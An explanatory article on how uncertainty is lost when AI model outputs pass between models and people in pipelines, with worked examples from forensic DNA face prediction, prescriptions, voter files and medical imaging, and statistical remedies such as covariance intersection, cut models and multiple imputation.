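# When One AI Model's Prediction Becomes Another Model's Evidence: How Uncertainty Is Lost and How to Preserve It

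## What does it mean for one model's guess to become another model's evidence?

AI systems increasingly take another AI model's output as their input. In a California murder investigation, for example, Parabon NanoLabs used a machine-learning model to predict a face from DNA that police had found at the crime scene. In 2020, a detective asked for a facial recognition search on the result. *Cops Used DNA to Predict a Suspect's Face* (Mehrotra, 2024) reports that his request described the predicted face as "a photo of the possible suspect".

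The DNA was evidence about the man who left it, and the face was a guess from that evidence. Any match the software returned would have been a further guess based on the first, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, called "a second layer of speculation". In his request, which Mehrotra quotes, the detective stated that Parabon had reconstructed the face from DNA, but he also called the result a "photo", the usual word for something a camera has recorded.

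### Observations and predictions

An *observation* is a record made by measuring or witnessing the case at hand, such as a potassium value from a patient's blood sample. A *prediction* is a model's inference about something it did not observe. It can be a label, a number, a text or an image, such as the face drawn from DNA. A prediction does not have to be about the future, so a model that fills in the missing part of a scan is also predicting.

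The line between the two is less clear than these definitions suggest. *Reanalyses and Observations* (Parker, 2016) examines it for weather data. A reanalysis combines old instrument readings with a weather model's forecasts to estimate conditions at every point of a grid, including points where no instrument stood. Scientists often call the result "observations". Parker reviewed the usual ways of distinguishing reanalyses from observations and found that inference doesn't separate them, because both involve it. Meteorologists correct a rain gauge's reading for the rain that wind carried past it, and they may calculate humidity from two temperatures and a pressure. Reanalyses also rely on forecasts, which ordinary measurements do not, but Parker found that this matters only if the forecasts make the results less accurate.

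The difference that held up is that people usually know more about the errors in observations than about those in reanalyses. A thermometer's manufacturer can test it against a reference standard and tell the buyer what error remains, for example 0.15°C either way. Many reanalyses give one best value for each grid point and no estimate of its error, partly because nobody has an accurate record of the whole atmosphere to compare them with. Even so, Parker warned against ranking values only by whether they are called observations or reanalyses. Some observations come with poor error estimates, and some reanalysis values, such as surface temperatures in regions with many instruments, are probably quite accurate.

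An observation can be wrong, and a prediction with a well-measured error rate can be better evidence than a careless measurement. Labeling data as an observation or a prediction helps users know what to ask about it. For a blood value, a user would want to know about the instrument and the sample. A user who mistakes a predicted face for a photograph will not ask which model made it, from what input, and how often that model has been right in similar cases.

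Mislabelling also affects models that learn from the data. *Reanalyses in the Age of Machine Learning* points out that researchers often train and evaluate machine-learning models on reanalyses, although observations constrain some variables much more than others. Where the constraint is weak, one model's estimate can become the target that another model is trained on or evaluated against.

A *hallucination* is content that a model generates without support in its input or in fact, such as a fracture reported from an X-ray that shows none. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a test in which Huppertz and colleagues gave 206 clinical images to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model now several generations old. Its 412 responses contained 258 findings that were not in the images. A model can also be wrong without hallucinating, for example by mistaking a real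 shadow on an X-ray for pneumonia.

### Pipelines, handoffs and records

A *pipeline* is a sequence of models, tools and people in which each works on the output of the one before. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an office assistant that answers questions about company policy. A search tool retrieves passages from the rules, a language model drafts an answer from them, a verifier checks the draft, and a human reviews the cases that remain doubtful.

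The *upstream* model produces an output, and the *downstream* model or system takes it as input. In the office assistant, the drafting model is upstream of the verifier and downstream of the search tool. A *handoff* is the point where one component's output becomes another's input, as when the draft answer reaches the verifier.

An *agent* is a language model that takes actions over several steps, such as searching, running tools or instructing other models. To book a trip, an agent might look up fares, compare them and fill in the airline's form. Later steps use the results of earlier ones, so even a single agent can act as a pipeline.

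*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on about 80 of them. One dry day does not show the forecaster was badly calibrated, because calibration is a property of many claims taken together.

*Provenance* is the record of where a piece of information came from and what people or programs did to it. *PROV-DM*, a data model from the web standards body W3C, defines it as information about the "entities, activities, and people involved in producing a piece of data", which others can use to judge the data's quality or reliability. For the California face, a provenance note might read: "Predicted by a model from crime-scene DNA; haircut and moustache added by an artist."

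A downstream user generally needs both a calibrated probability and a record of provenance. From the note on the face, a detective would learn that the image is a guess, but not how good the guess is. If he saw only "90%", he wouldn't know what the figure referred to. Xia and colleagues repeatedly found this second problem in their survey, where a score that a checking model gave to one intermediate step can later be treated as a score for the whole answer.

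### Passing on an error and dropping the doubt

A handoff can fail in two ways. The upstream claim may be wrong, and the downstream component may build on it. Or the claim, whether or not it is correct, may arrive without any sign of how uncertain it was. People tend to treat these as one problem, probably because the cases that become public usually involve both, but they need different fixes. A more accurate upstream model reduces the number of errors, while preserving the uncertainty requires changing what the handoff transmits.

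In an invented example, a model transcribes a smudged, handwritten prescription for a pharmacist. It assigns 70% probability to "15 mg" and 30% to "75 mg". The model is well calibrated, so about three in ten of the readings it gives 70% are wrong.

| | Doubt kept: "15 mg, 70%; possibly 75 mg" | Doubt dropped: "15 mg" |
|---|---|---|
| Claim right: the doctor wrote 15 mg | The pharmacist rings the doctor, who confirms the dose. The cost is one phone call. | The patient gets the correct dose. The pharmacist has treated a 70% guess as the doctor's own instruction. |
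| Claim wrong: the doctor wrote 75 mg | The pharmacist rings the doctor, who corrects the dose. The error goes no further. | The patient gets a fifth of the intended dose, and nothing in the order prompts anyone to check. |

Nobody is harmed in the top right-hand cell, so it is easy to overlook, but the pharmacist followed the same procedure as in the cell below. Over 100 such prescriptions, a pharmacist following that procedure would give about 70 patients the right dose and 30 the wrong one, with the same confidence each time. An auditor who saw only a few of the 70 might conclude that the transcription step needs no checking.

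The misuse shows when other evidence turns up. Suppose the patient brings in an old bottle labelled 75 mg. A pharmacist who knows that the transcription of 15 mg is uncertain will see the bottle as a strong reason to ring the doctor. One who believes that the doctor clearly wrote 15 mg may reasonably infer that the dose has changed, and set the bottle aside. This second pharmacist gives the transcription too much weight, even if the dose really has changed to 15 mg.

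The bottom-left cell shows how a wrong guess can be recoverable. An employee asks Xia and colleagues' office assistant about an exception for a contractor, and the search returns rules that mostly cover employees. The assistant can still draft an answer, which may well be wrong. If it also warns that its coverage of contractors looks incomplete and recommends a human review, the employee has a reason to wait. Recovery depends on somebody being able to check the answer, and on the potential mistake being serious enough to justify the check.

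Passing on uncertainty matters even when models are more accurate. If the transcription model were right 95 times in 100, far fewer patients would get the wrong dose, but a pharmacist who saw only the dose could not tell the five wrong readings from the 95 correct ones. The confidence figure must also match how often the model is right. If the model attached 99% confidence to readings that are right 70% of the time, the handoff could preserve that figure and the pharmacist would still not call to check the dose.

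The recipient of a guess can also try to re-estimate how uncertain it is. A pharmacist, for example, might notice that 15 mg is an unusual dose for the drug. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept that re-estimation is useful and often necessary, but argue that it cannot fully restore the information the upstream model had. In this case, the pharmacist would still not know that the model's other candidate was 75 mg.

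### Why predictions pass for observations

The most ordinary reason is that a guess and a piece of evidence can share the same format. A predicted face and a photograph can both be image files, a drafted note fills the same chart entry as a doctor's note, and an inferred value sits in the same database field as a measured one. The receiving software usually checks whether the input has the right form. Shi and colleagues describe how people and programs then mistake correct form for reliability, so a filled-in field looks validated. They call this *confidence laundering*, the repackaging of a doubtful upstream decision as a clean output that downstream components trust too much. Security checks do not remove the problem. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) warns that a compromised system can put a valid digital signature on false evidence, so a valid signature does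 not show that the evidence is true.

Another reason is that language models write fluently even when the request is vague or falls outside their effective knowledge. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) uses the term "confidence laundering" for the effect on human readers, who trust a weak statistical analysis because it has the vocabulary and layout of a rigorous one. The analyst need not intend to deceive anyone, and typically believes the method is sound.

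The effect is measurable with images. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mixed 320 real chest X-rays showing disease with 1,280 generated by two general-purpose AI models, and asked four radiologists to judge each one. The radiologists recognised 45% of the generated images as synthetic and mistook 7.6% of the real ones for synthetic. They detected 56% of the images generated from a text description alone, but 34% of those for which the model had started from a real, healthy X-ray of someone of the same sex and similar age.

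Other specialists have had similar trouble. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, a study of pituitary tumours, two neuroradiologists labelled about 19% of the synthetic MRI images as synthetic, but also about 17% of the real ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart. Gastroenterologists did somewhat better in *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, sorting real, altered and synthetic colonoscopy images with 61% accuracy. More senior doctors had no significant advantage. The result depended heavily on the generator, since one type left visible artefacts that the doctors spotted easily.

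All three tests asked doctors to look for fakes. Doctors would presumably catch fewer in routine work, where nobody has raised the possibility. On the other hand, a hospital system normally records which scanner produced an image and when. Wang and colleagues had stripped the identifying details from their files, so their result shows what an expert can tell from the picture alone.

The last reason is that the receiving system often has no field for uncertainty. A form that asks for a dose, for example, accepts only one value. Shi and colleagues point out that a near-tie between several options can therefore produce the same output as a confident choice. A transcription model that favours 15 mg by 51% to 49% and one that favours it by 99% to 1% would both enter "15 mg", and nobody reading that field later could tell the two apart.

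### Why such chains are common in late 2026

Developers now routinely build language models into larger software systems, where the models search documents, call tools and check one another's work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) reports that deployment of agents rose sharply in 2025 and kept its momentum into early 2026. Its definition of an agent includes delegating tasks to other agents with little or no human oversight, and each delegation creates at least one handoff. It also notes that leading AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, so one model's verdict on another informs safety decisions.

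Generating the material has become easier too. Wang and colleagues produced their X-rays by prompting commercial models, without training a specialised one.

In forensic work, police may use software to search for photographs that match a face a model predicted or reconstructed. In medicine, a model may draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation or synthesise a scan, and a doctor or a second model may read the result as part of the patient's record. In agentic systems, one agent may search for pages and summarise them, and another may act on the summary without seeing the pages.

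## How does a prediction lose its uncertainty when it is passed on?

A downstream model that receives a guess should work out its answer for every value the upstream model thinks possible, and then average those answers, weighting each by the upstream model's probability. Write x for the evidence the upstream model had, z for what it guessed, and y for what the downstream model has to determine. The rule is then

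p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | z, x) p(z | x)

where Σ_z means "add up over every possible value of z". It follows directly from the laws of probability.

A model reads the smudged prescription as 15 mg with 70% probability and as 75 mg with 30%. Suppose the patient already takes a second drug, and the combination causes a dangerous fall in blood pressure in 2% of patients at 15 mg and in 40% at 75 mg. This patient's risk is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 40%, or 13.4%. A program that received only "15 mg" would report 2%. A better model of drug interactions would not fix this, because the program did not receive the 30% probability that the dose is 75 mg.

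The first term of the formula contains x as well as z, so the downstream model may need the original evidence too. If the prescription also gives the patient's age, and age affects the risk, then a handoff that transmits only the dose loses relevant information, even if it includes a probability for each possible dose. The handoff can omit the original evidence only if that evidence has no further bearing on the answer once the dose is known.

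A paragraph or an image has too many possible values to list. Developers can instead sample by running the whole chain 100 times, letting each model pick one output at random according to its probabilities, and counting how often each final answer appears. This estimates the same average if the models' probabilities are well calibrated. It also takes 100 times as much computation as a single run, which is one reason developers take shortcuts.

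### Keeping only the likeliest value

The most common shortcut is to pass on only the most likely candidate. The near-tie and the confident choice that Shi and colleagues describe then look the same, and the problem gets worse when a system combines several such choices.

The Intercept's *How to Build a Human* describes a free tool by the geneticist Susan Walsh that predicts eye, hair and skin colour from DNA, each reportedly with about 80% accuracy. Suppose detectives keep only the people on their list who match all three predictions. If the errors are independent, the probability that the true person stays on the list is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. If the three predictions are always wrong for the same people, it is 80%. If no one has more than one wrong prediction, the three 20% error rates add up to 60%, and the probability falls to 40%. The accuracy figures don't show which case applies,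 and independence is doubtful because some genetic markers affect more than one trait.

The 80% may also be too high for a particular population. *Evaluation of the Prediction Potential of the HIrisPlex-S System* (Caliebe, Bruder and colleagues, 2026) tested a widely used system that Walsh helped to develop, comparing its predictions with the colours that 152 people from northern Germany reported for themselves. The system's most likely category matched the reported eye colour for 102 of 152 people (67%), hair colour for 95 of 148 (64%) and skin colour for 85 of 152 (56%). The sample was small and fairly uniform, and the system is better at telling light colouring from dark than at separating neighbouring shades.

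| How the errors fall | True person survives, 80% accuracy for each trait | True person survives, accuracy as in Caliebe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping as little as possible | 40% | 0% |
| Independent | 51% | 24% |
| Overlapping as much as possible | 80% | 56% |

A filter that tolerates one mismatch does much better. With 80% accuracy and independent errors, it keeps the true person 90% of the time, though it leaves a longer list. The Intercept describes another option, in which detectives move redheads to the top of the list when the DNA suggests red hair, without removing anyone.

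Errors can also be concentrated in one group. The system misclassified all 47 people in the German sample with intermediate eyes, meaning neither clearly blue nor clearly brown. It labelled 34 of them blue and 13 brown. It gave everyone a low probability of having intermediate eyes, so intermediate was never the most probable category. The published accuracy for intermediate eyes is still 69%, because every blue-eyed or brown-eyed person the system did not call intermediate also counts as correct. A downstream user who received only "69% accurate" would not know that the system had missed everyone with intermediate eyes.

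The same effect distorts totals. Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, examined a commercial file of US voters. The vendor had inferred each person's race from information such as name and address, and recorded the most likely category. In North Carolina, where voters can state their race when they register, the share labelled African-American was 28.2% below the share who described themselves that way. Of that 28.2%, poorly calibrated probabilities accounted for 16.3 points, and recording the most likely category accounted for the other 11.9.

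Better calibration would not have removed the second part. Imagine 100 voters, each with a 30% probability of being Black and a 70% probability of being white. If the probabilities are calibrated, about 30 of the voters are Black, but choosing the likeliest label for each voter records all 100 as white, even though each label is the best available guess. Dong and colleagues proved that calibrated predictions can still produce this bias unless they identify everyone perfectly. In 48 of the 50 states, taking the likeliest label gave a lower count of voters of colour than adding up the probabilities.

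Accepting only confident predictions made the undercount in the voter file worse, because the model was less often confident about minority voters. In the German study, a cut-off of 70% left only 38 of 148 people with a predicted hair colour. It kept 136 of 152 eye-colour predictions but did not make them noticeably more reliable. Someone who needs only a total can do better by adding up the probabilities instead of assigning labels.

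### Calculating from the average

A program can also pass on an average. This causes a different error when the next step does more than add or multiply by a constant, even though an average seems to represent the uncertainty better.

Suppose a model assigns equal probability to a spherical tumour on a scan being 1 cm or 3 cm across. Volume grows with the cube of the diameter, so the two possible volumes are 0.5 and 14.1 cubic centimetres, and the expected volume is 7.3. A downstream program that receives only the average diameter, 2 cm, calculates a volume of 4.2 cubic centimetres.

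The general result is Jensen's inequality. If a curve bends upwards, as the cube does, applying it to the average input gives less than the average output. If it bends downwards, like the effect of a drug that levels off at high doses, the result is more than the average output. On a straight line the two are equal. When the possible diameters lie symmetrically around their mean m, with standard deviation s, the average cube is m³ + 3ms², which here is 8 + 6. Had the model been choosing between 1.9 cm and 2.1 cm, the average cube would have been 8.06, a negligible difference from 8. The downstream program needs the standard deviation as well as the mean to get the volume right.

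However, two numbers are not always enough. If surgeons operate on tumours wider than 2.5 cm, an average of 2 cm suggests not operating, although this tumour has an even chance of being above the limit. The upstream model gave a width of 2 cm zero probability. Losing this uncertainty would also tend to make the margins of error too narrow in a statistical analysis of many patients.

### Counting one source several times

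The errors described so far arise from a single guess. Others arise when a system combines several pieces of evidence without accounting for their shared origin.

A *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. If a test comes back positive for 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 9. Multiplying the odds of the hypothesis by this ratio gives the updated odds. A patient with a 10% chance of having the disease has odds of 1 to 9. A positive result raises those odds to 9 to 9, which is a 50% chance.

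Suppose that software copies this result into a report, a summary and a database field, and a downstream model treats all three as separate findings. The model multiplies the odds by 9 three times instead of once. The odds become 81 to 1 and the probability about 99%, although the patient has had only one test, which supports only an even chance. This error is called *double counting*, and it can happen even when every component reads its input correctly.

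Exact copies are easy to weigh because the second and third add nothing. Reports that share a source but add some information of their own are harder. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much weight such reports should get in a simple artificial world where each report is right 65% of the time, for different levels of correlation between the errors of reports from one source. The last column below applies the paper's weights to an even prior.

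| Correlation between reports from one source | Three agreeing reports are worth | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 independent reports | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.0 | 65% |

Shao and colleagues cite an older formula for normally distributed errors, in which k reports with correlation ρ are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent reports. At a correlation of 0.5, ten reports are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and no number of reports is equivalent to more than 2. An agent that gathers fifty web pages based on one press release may therefore have little more evidence than it had after the first few.

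A common remedy is to tell the downstream language model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on four commercial models in 2,976 artificial cases with known correct answers. In 744 of these cases, reports from one source erred independently, so following the instruction meant ignoring good evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it almost exactly in all 744, and their probabilities went from nearly perfect to off by roughly 20 percentage points in a typical case. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165, but its answers improved slightly. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent and improved them when the reports were copies.

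So a developer cannot assume that the instruction helps just because the model follows it. The test was also easier than real use, because the prompts stated how reliable the reports were and how strongly they depended on each other. That information is often missing in a real pipeline, so a model that weighs evidence correctly when given the dependence may not do so there.

Asking several different models does not reliably provide independent evidence either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Disagreement could therefore have alerted a downstream system to the error in 40% of these cases, rather than 67%. Models from the same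 company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One pair of models from Google and the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both missed.

These models were from 2025 and earlier, but the pattern recurs in a newer test. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one.

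Kim and colleagues also found that models used as graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. This happens because a grader that shares a mistake with the model it is grading marks the wrong answer as correct. A developer who treats the grader's approval as a second opinion is again counting part of the evidence twice.

### Combining evidence when the overlap is unknown

Engineers who track vehicles and aircraft have faced this problem for decades. Several sensors follow the same object and exchange estimates, and after a few exchanges nobody can tell which measurements went into which estimate. In the 1990s, Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed *covariance intersection*, a method that produces a conservative combined estimate even when the overlap between the inputs is unknown.

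For a single quantity, let P₁ and P₂ be the variances of two estimates, that is, the squares of their typical errors. If the errors are independent, the variance P of the best combination satisfies

1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂

and covariance intersection replaces this with

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1 that the system chooses to make the result as precise as possible. Because the two weights add up to 1, information that both estimates contain enters the total only once.

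Two estimates with a variance of 4 each would combine to a variance of 2 under the first formula. Under the second, the variance stays at 4 because the two might be copies. With only one quantity, covariance intersection keeps the better estimate. It can improve on both estimates when they are accurate about different quantities. Suppose one car estimates a cyclist's position with variance 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, and a second car's variances are the reverse. Covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in each direction, a total of 3.6, compared with 10 for either car alone. If the errors were independent, the ordinary formula would give 0.9 in each direction, so the variance from covariance intersection would be twice as large as necessary.

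Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, show what happens without this precaution. In their simulation, a truck and a car track a van approaching a junction and exchange their estimates. When they treat these estimates as independent, they count shared information twice, and their combined estimate becomes too confident. They then give new measurements too little weight, so the estimate continues past the junction after the van has turned. When they use covariance intersection, the estimate follows the turn.

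Covariance intersection guarantees that the stated uncertainty is never smaller than the true one, whatever the overlap, but only if the original estimates were not overconfident. If an upstream model's stated variance is 1 and the true variance is 10, the method will not correct the error. The guarantee also applies only to numerical estimates with known variances, so it does not cover a paragraph of text.

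We can adapt the arithmetic to likelihood ratios by raising each one to an exponent, with the exponents adding up to 1. Three copies of a finding with ratio 9, each with exponent one third, multiply to 9 again, which puts the patient's probability back at 50%. If the three findings came from independent tests, this method would discard most of the evidence. The formal guarantee does not cover this version, so it is best seen as a cautious default when nobody knows where the findings came from.

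Systems can avoid part of the problem by sending what each new measurement added instead of their full updated estimates. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends this where possible, because the additions are closer to independent, and reserves covariance intersection for cases where this is not enough. In the medical example, the upstream system would send "one test, likelihood ratio 9" and an identifier for the test, and the recipient would calculate the final probability. If the recipient received the same identifier three times, it could count the test only once.

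### Detail that comes from the training data

A generated output usually contains more detail than its evidence can support. A predicted face has to show an age, a weight and a hairstyle, whether or not the DNA reveals them. Parabon's composites fill in such features with defaults. The Intercept reports that they show the person as a young adult with a body mass index of 22, and that the company acknowledges it cannot predict hairstyle or weight. Walsh told The Intercept that predictions should come as separate probabilities, such as the likelihood of brown eyes. A trait with no evidence behind it can then be left out.

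The *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, sets a limit on what such detail can be worth. Let T be the truth about the case, X the evidence, and Z anything that a program makes from X without further access to the case. Then

I(T; Z) ≤ I(T; X)

where I, the *mutual information*, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Processing can preserve the evidence or lose some of it, but cannot add to it.

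For example, a test that distinguishes two equally common blood groups and is right 80% of the time provides 0.28 bits of information about the group, where 1 bit would identify the group with certainty. If a second program passes on the result but reverses one result in ten, its output is right 74% of the time and provides 0.17 bits. A perfect second program would keep all 0.28 bits, but no program could add to them without examining the blood again.

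Later models can still be useful, because the theorem compares what an ideal reader could learn from X and from Z, and real readers are not ideal. They may not understand a DNA sequence, or may not know how common a trait is. Suppose a DNA test says "blue eyes" and is right 80% of the time for either colour, in a region where 95% of people have brown eyes. The probability that this person's eyes are blue is only 17%. A downstream model that knows the local figures can correct a reader who would have believed the 80%. This correction comes from knowledge about the region and would be the same for anyone there with the same test result. It improves the guesses on average, but most of the few people who do have blue eyes will be described as brown-eyed.

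General knowledge can also be counted twice. In the earlier example, a patient with a 10% prior had a finding with a likelihood ratio of 9, and the upstream model correctly reported 50%. A downstream model might treat that 50% as raw evidence and adjust it for the disease being rare. It would then apply the prior odds of 1 to 9 a second time and arrive back at 10%, as if there had been no finding. Here double counting pulls the estimate towards the typical case.

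Readers can't easily tell from the output alone which details came from the evidence. Generating a face twenty times from the same DNA reveals some of the uncertainty, but it doesn't reveal default assumptions, such as a body mass index of 22, if they are the same in every version. A better check is to change the DNA. A feature that stays the same whatever DNA is used did not come from the DNA. This check is incomplete because a feature that changes with the DNA may, for example, describe only what is typical of people with that person's ancestry.

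The inequality stops applying when a later model obtains new evidence about the case. An agent that looks up the patient's pharmacy record, or asks the doctor what the prescription said, can justifiably be more certain than the model that read the handwriting.

### Cutting feedback from a doubtful model

Statisticians often build a large model by joining smaller ones, which they call *modules*. In an ordinary Bayesian analysis, all the data influence all the modules. This makes good use of the evidence if every module is sound, but a fault in one module can distort the conclusions drawn from the others, as *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models* (2023) explains.

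Much of the early work on this problem came from drug research, according to *Variational inference for cutting feedback in misspecified models* (2021). One module describes a drug's concentration in the blood over time, and another its effects on the body. Researchers usually trust the first more, because realistic models of a drug's effects are hard to specify. If the second module is wrong, fitting the two together may distort the estimated concentrations to match the observed effects.

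A *cut model* prevents this by letting information flow in one direction only. Write c for the concentration, e for the strength of the effect, A for the blood samples and B for the measurements of the effect. The two analyses are

ordinary: p(c | A, B) p(e | c, B)

cut: p(c | A) p(e | c, B)

The cut version differs only in that it estimates the concentration without B. It still passes on every possible concentration with its probability, and the estimate of the effect averages over them, as in the formula at the start of this section. *Stochastic Approximation Cut Algorithm for Inference in Modularized Bayesian Models* (2020) notes that researchers have used the same idea to study the health effects of air pollution, among other things.

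Many AI pipelines run in one direction because the upstream model finishes before the downstream one begins. They resemble cut models, but without the full set of possibilities, which is the most useful part. A cut protects only the upstream model from the downstream one, so if the doubtful model comes first, as with a face predicted from DNA, its errors still reach the downstream model. To contain them, an analyst would have to reverse the order by estimating as much as possible from observations alone and letting the prediction influence only the quantities that depend on it.

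The main drawback of cutting, even when the doubtful module comes last, is that good evidence can no longer correct the upstream estimate. Suppose the patient with the smudged prescription brings in an old bottle labelled 75 mg, which is nine times as likely if the doctor wrote 75 mg as if the doctor wrote 15 mg. An ordinary analysis raises the probability of 75 mg from 30% to 79%, while a cut analysis leaves it at 30%. Ignoring the bottle is wise if it might belong to somebody else, but otherwise it is a serious mistake.

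A second drawback is that the result is no longer a standard Bayesian posterior, which is the probability distribution that follows from a single model and all its data (*A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularised Bayesian Inference*, 2022). It is also harder to compute because the calculation needs the overall probability of the downstream data for each possible upstream value. This term cancels out in the ordinary analysis, but here statisticians have had to develop special approximations for it.

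*Semi-modular* inference is a compromise that reduces the doubtful module's influence on the others without removing it. A simple version for the prescription would take the square root of the bottle's likelihood ratio, reducing it from 9 to 3. The probability of 75 mg would then be 56%. The pharmacist, or whoever designs the pharmacist's software, still has to decide how much influence the bottle should have.

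## What goes wrong when predictions are analysed as if they were data, and what corrects it?

Researchers often need a variable that is too expensive to measure for everyone, such as body fat from a scan. They commonly measure it for a few people, use a model to predict it for the rest, and run ordinary statistics on the completed dataset. Errors in the individual predictions may not cancel out, even when the researcher only wants an average or a relationship.

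Suppose a model reads 10,000 patient records and flags 12% as showing diabetes. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 12.0% plus or minus 0.6 percentage points. Intervals calculated this way should contain the true value in 95 studies out of 100. Doctors then check by hand another 500 records drawn at random from the same hospital.

| | Has diabetes | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
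| Model flags the record | 37 | 25 | 62 |
| Model does not flag it | 8 | 430 | 438 |
| Total | 45 | 455 | 500 |

The model is right about 93% of these records, but it produces three false positives for every case it misses, so its predictions give a rate of 12.4% when the true rate in the sample is 9.0%. More predictions would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate. With a million records, it would be 0.06 percentage points either side of roughly the same wrong figure.

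### Bias and missing variation

*Do We Really Even Need Data?* (Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues, 2025) traces all such failures to bias and understated variance. The diabetes estimate is biased because the analyst measured how often the model flags a record, not how often patients have diabetes. Its margin of 0.6 points is also too small, because it accounts for chance variation in which records the hospital holds but not for the model's mistakes.

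For predicted quantities, such as a percentage of body fat, the missing variance follows from the *law of total variance*. Write Y for the true value and X for the information the model uses. Then

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

where E means an average and Var a variance. The first term on the right is how much the best guess differs from person to person. The second is how much people with the same X differ from one another. A model trained to minimise squared error outputs something close to E[Y | X], the average for people with that X. Its predictions therefore contain only the first kind of variation.

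The loss can be large even with a good model. *Large scale phenotype imputation and in vivo functional validation* used body measurements to predict the results of body-fat scans, which were available for 4,366 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health database. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.81 with the scans. In an ordinary least-squares regression, that means the predictions have about 66% of the variance of the true values. If body fat follows a bell curve, 2.3% of people are more than two standard deviations above the mean, but only 0.7% of the predictions would be that high, so an analyst using the predictions to count people with very high body fat would miss most of them.

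The law does not apply in this way to yes/no labels, which can vary more than the truth. The diabetes flags vary more because the flagged share, 12%, is closer to an even split than the true share, 9%.

### Why an accurate model can still mislead

Salerno and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated outcome that is the sum of ten independent factors and some noise, all equally variable. The researcher wants to estimate the effect of the first factor, which is 1. A model that uses only the other nine factors can explain up to 82% of the variation in the outcome. But its predictions do not depend on the first factor, so regressing them on that factor gives an effect near zero.

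A model that uses only the first two factors explains at most 18% of the variation, but the regression then gives an effect close to 1. The estimate's standard error is about a third of what it should be, because the predictions omit the noise and the variation from the other eight factors. A researcher who chose the more accurate model would get the effect wrong.

The same thing happens with real data. Salerno and colleagues estimated turnout in the 2008 election from Florida voter records, which include each person's self-reported race. They compared each racial group's true turnout with the estimate they got by predicting race from surnames.

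| Group | Accuracy of the guess | True turnout | Turnout using guesses | Corrected turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80% | 74.9% | 73.9% | 74.9% |
| Black | 88% | 71.6% | 71.5% | 71.4% |
| Hispanic | 94% | 62.8% | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| Asian | 99% | 61.0% | 60.7% | 60.9% |
| Other | 96% | 63.8% | 62.1% | 63.3% |

The error is largest for "Other", even though the guesses for that group are 96% accurate. As with intermediate eye colour, that accuracy comes mostly from people the model correctly left out of the group. The surname model scored 0.52 at recognising members, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column uses a correction described below, for which the researchers assumed they knew the true race of only 20% of voters. The correction reduced the error for four groups and slightly increased it for Black voters, whose original figure was already almost exact.

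Simple formulas can cause this problem as well as machine learning models. Body mass index predicts body fat from height and weight, and it correlates strongly with scan measurements. Salerno and colleagues estimated how obesity relates to age, sex and race, using both the index and a scan to define obesity. The estimated effects differed in size between the two definitions, and for some groups they also differed in direction.

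### Multiple imputation

*Multiple imputation*, which the statistician Donald Rubin developed for missing data, averages over possible versions of a whole dataset. The analyst fills in the missing values several times, at random, and checks how much the answer changes.

In the diabetes example, 37 of the 62 flagged patients (60%) and 8 of the 438 unflagged patients (1.8%) in the 500 checked records have the disease. A program uses these rates as probabilities to randomly assign each of the 10,000 unchecked patients a disease status. It does this 100 times, varying the two probabilities slightly before each round because they come from only 500 records. The analyst then calculates the disease rate in each of the 100 completed datasets and averages the results, which gives 8.8%.

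Rubin's rule for the total variance T is

T = W + (1 + 1/m) B

where m is the number of completed datasets. W is the variance that the ordinary formula gives for a single completed dataset, averaged over all of them, and B is the variance of the estimates between datasets. Here W is about 0.08 and B about 0.83, in squared percentage points. T is then 0.92, which gives a margin of 1.9 points. An analyst who filled in the data only once would see W alone and report a margin of 0.6.

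The method depends on a good model of how the true value relates to the prediction and to every other variable in the analysis. If the program ignores smoking when it fills in diabetes status, a later comparison of smokers with non-smokers will tend to understate the difference in diabetes rates. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* that the method's intervals therefore carry no general guarantee. They cite experiments in which intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so less than 80% of the time.

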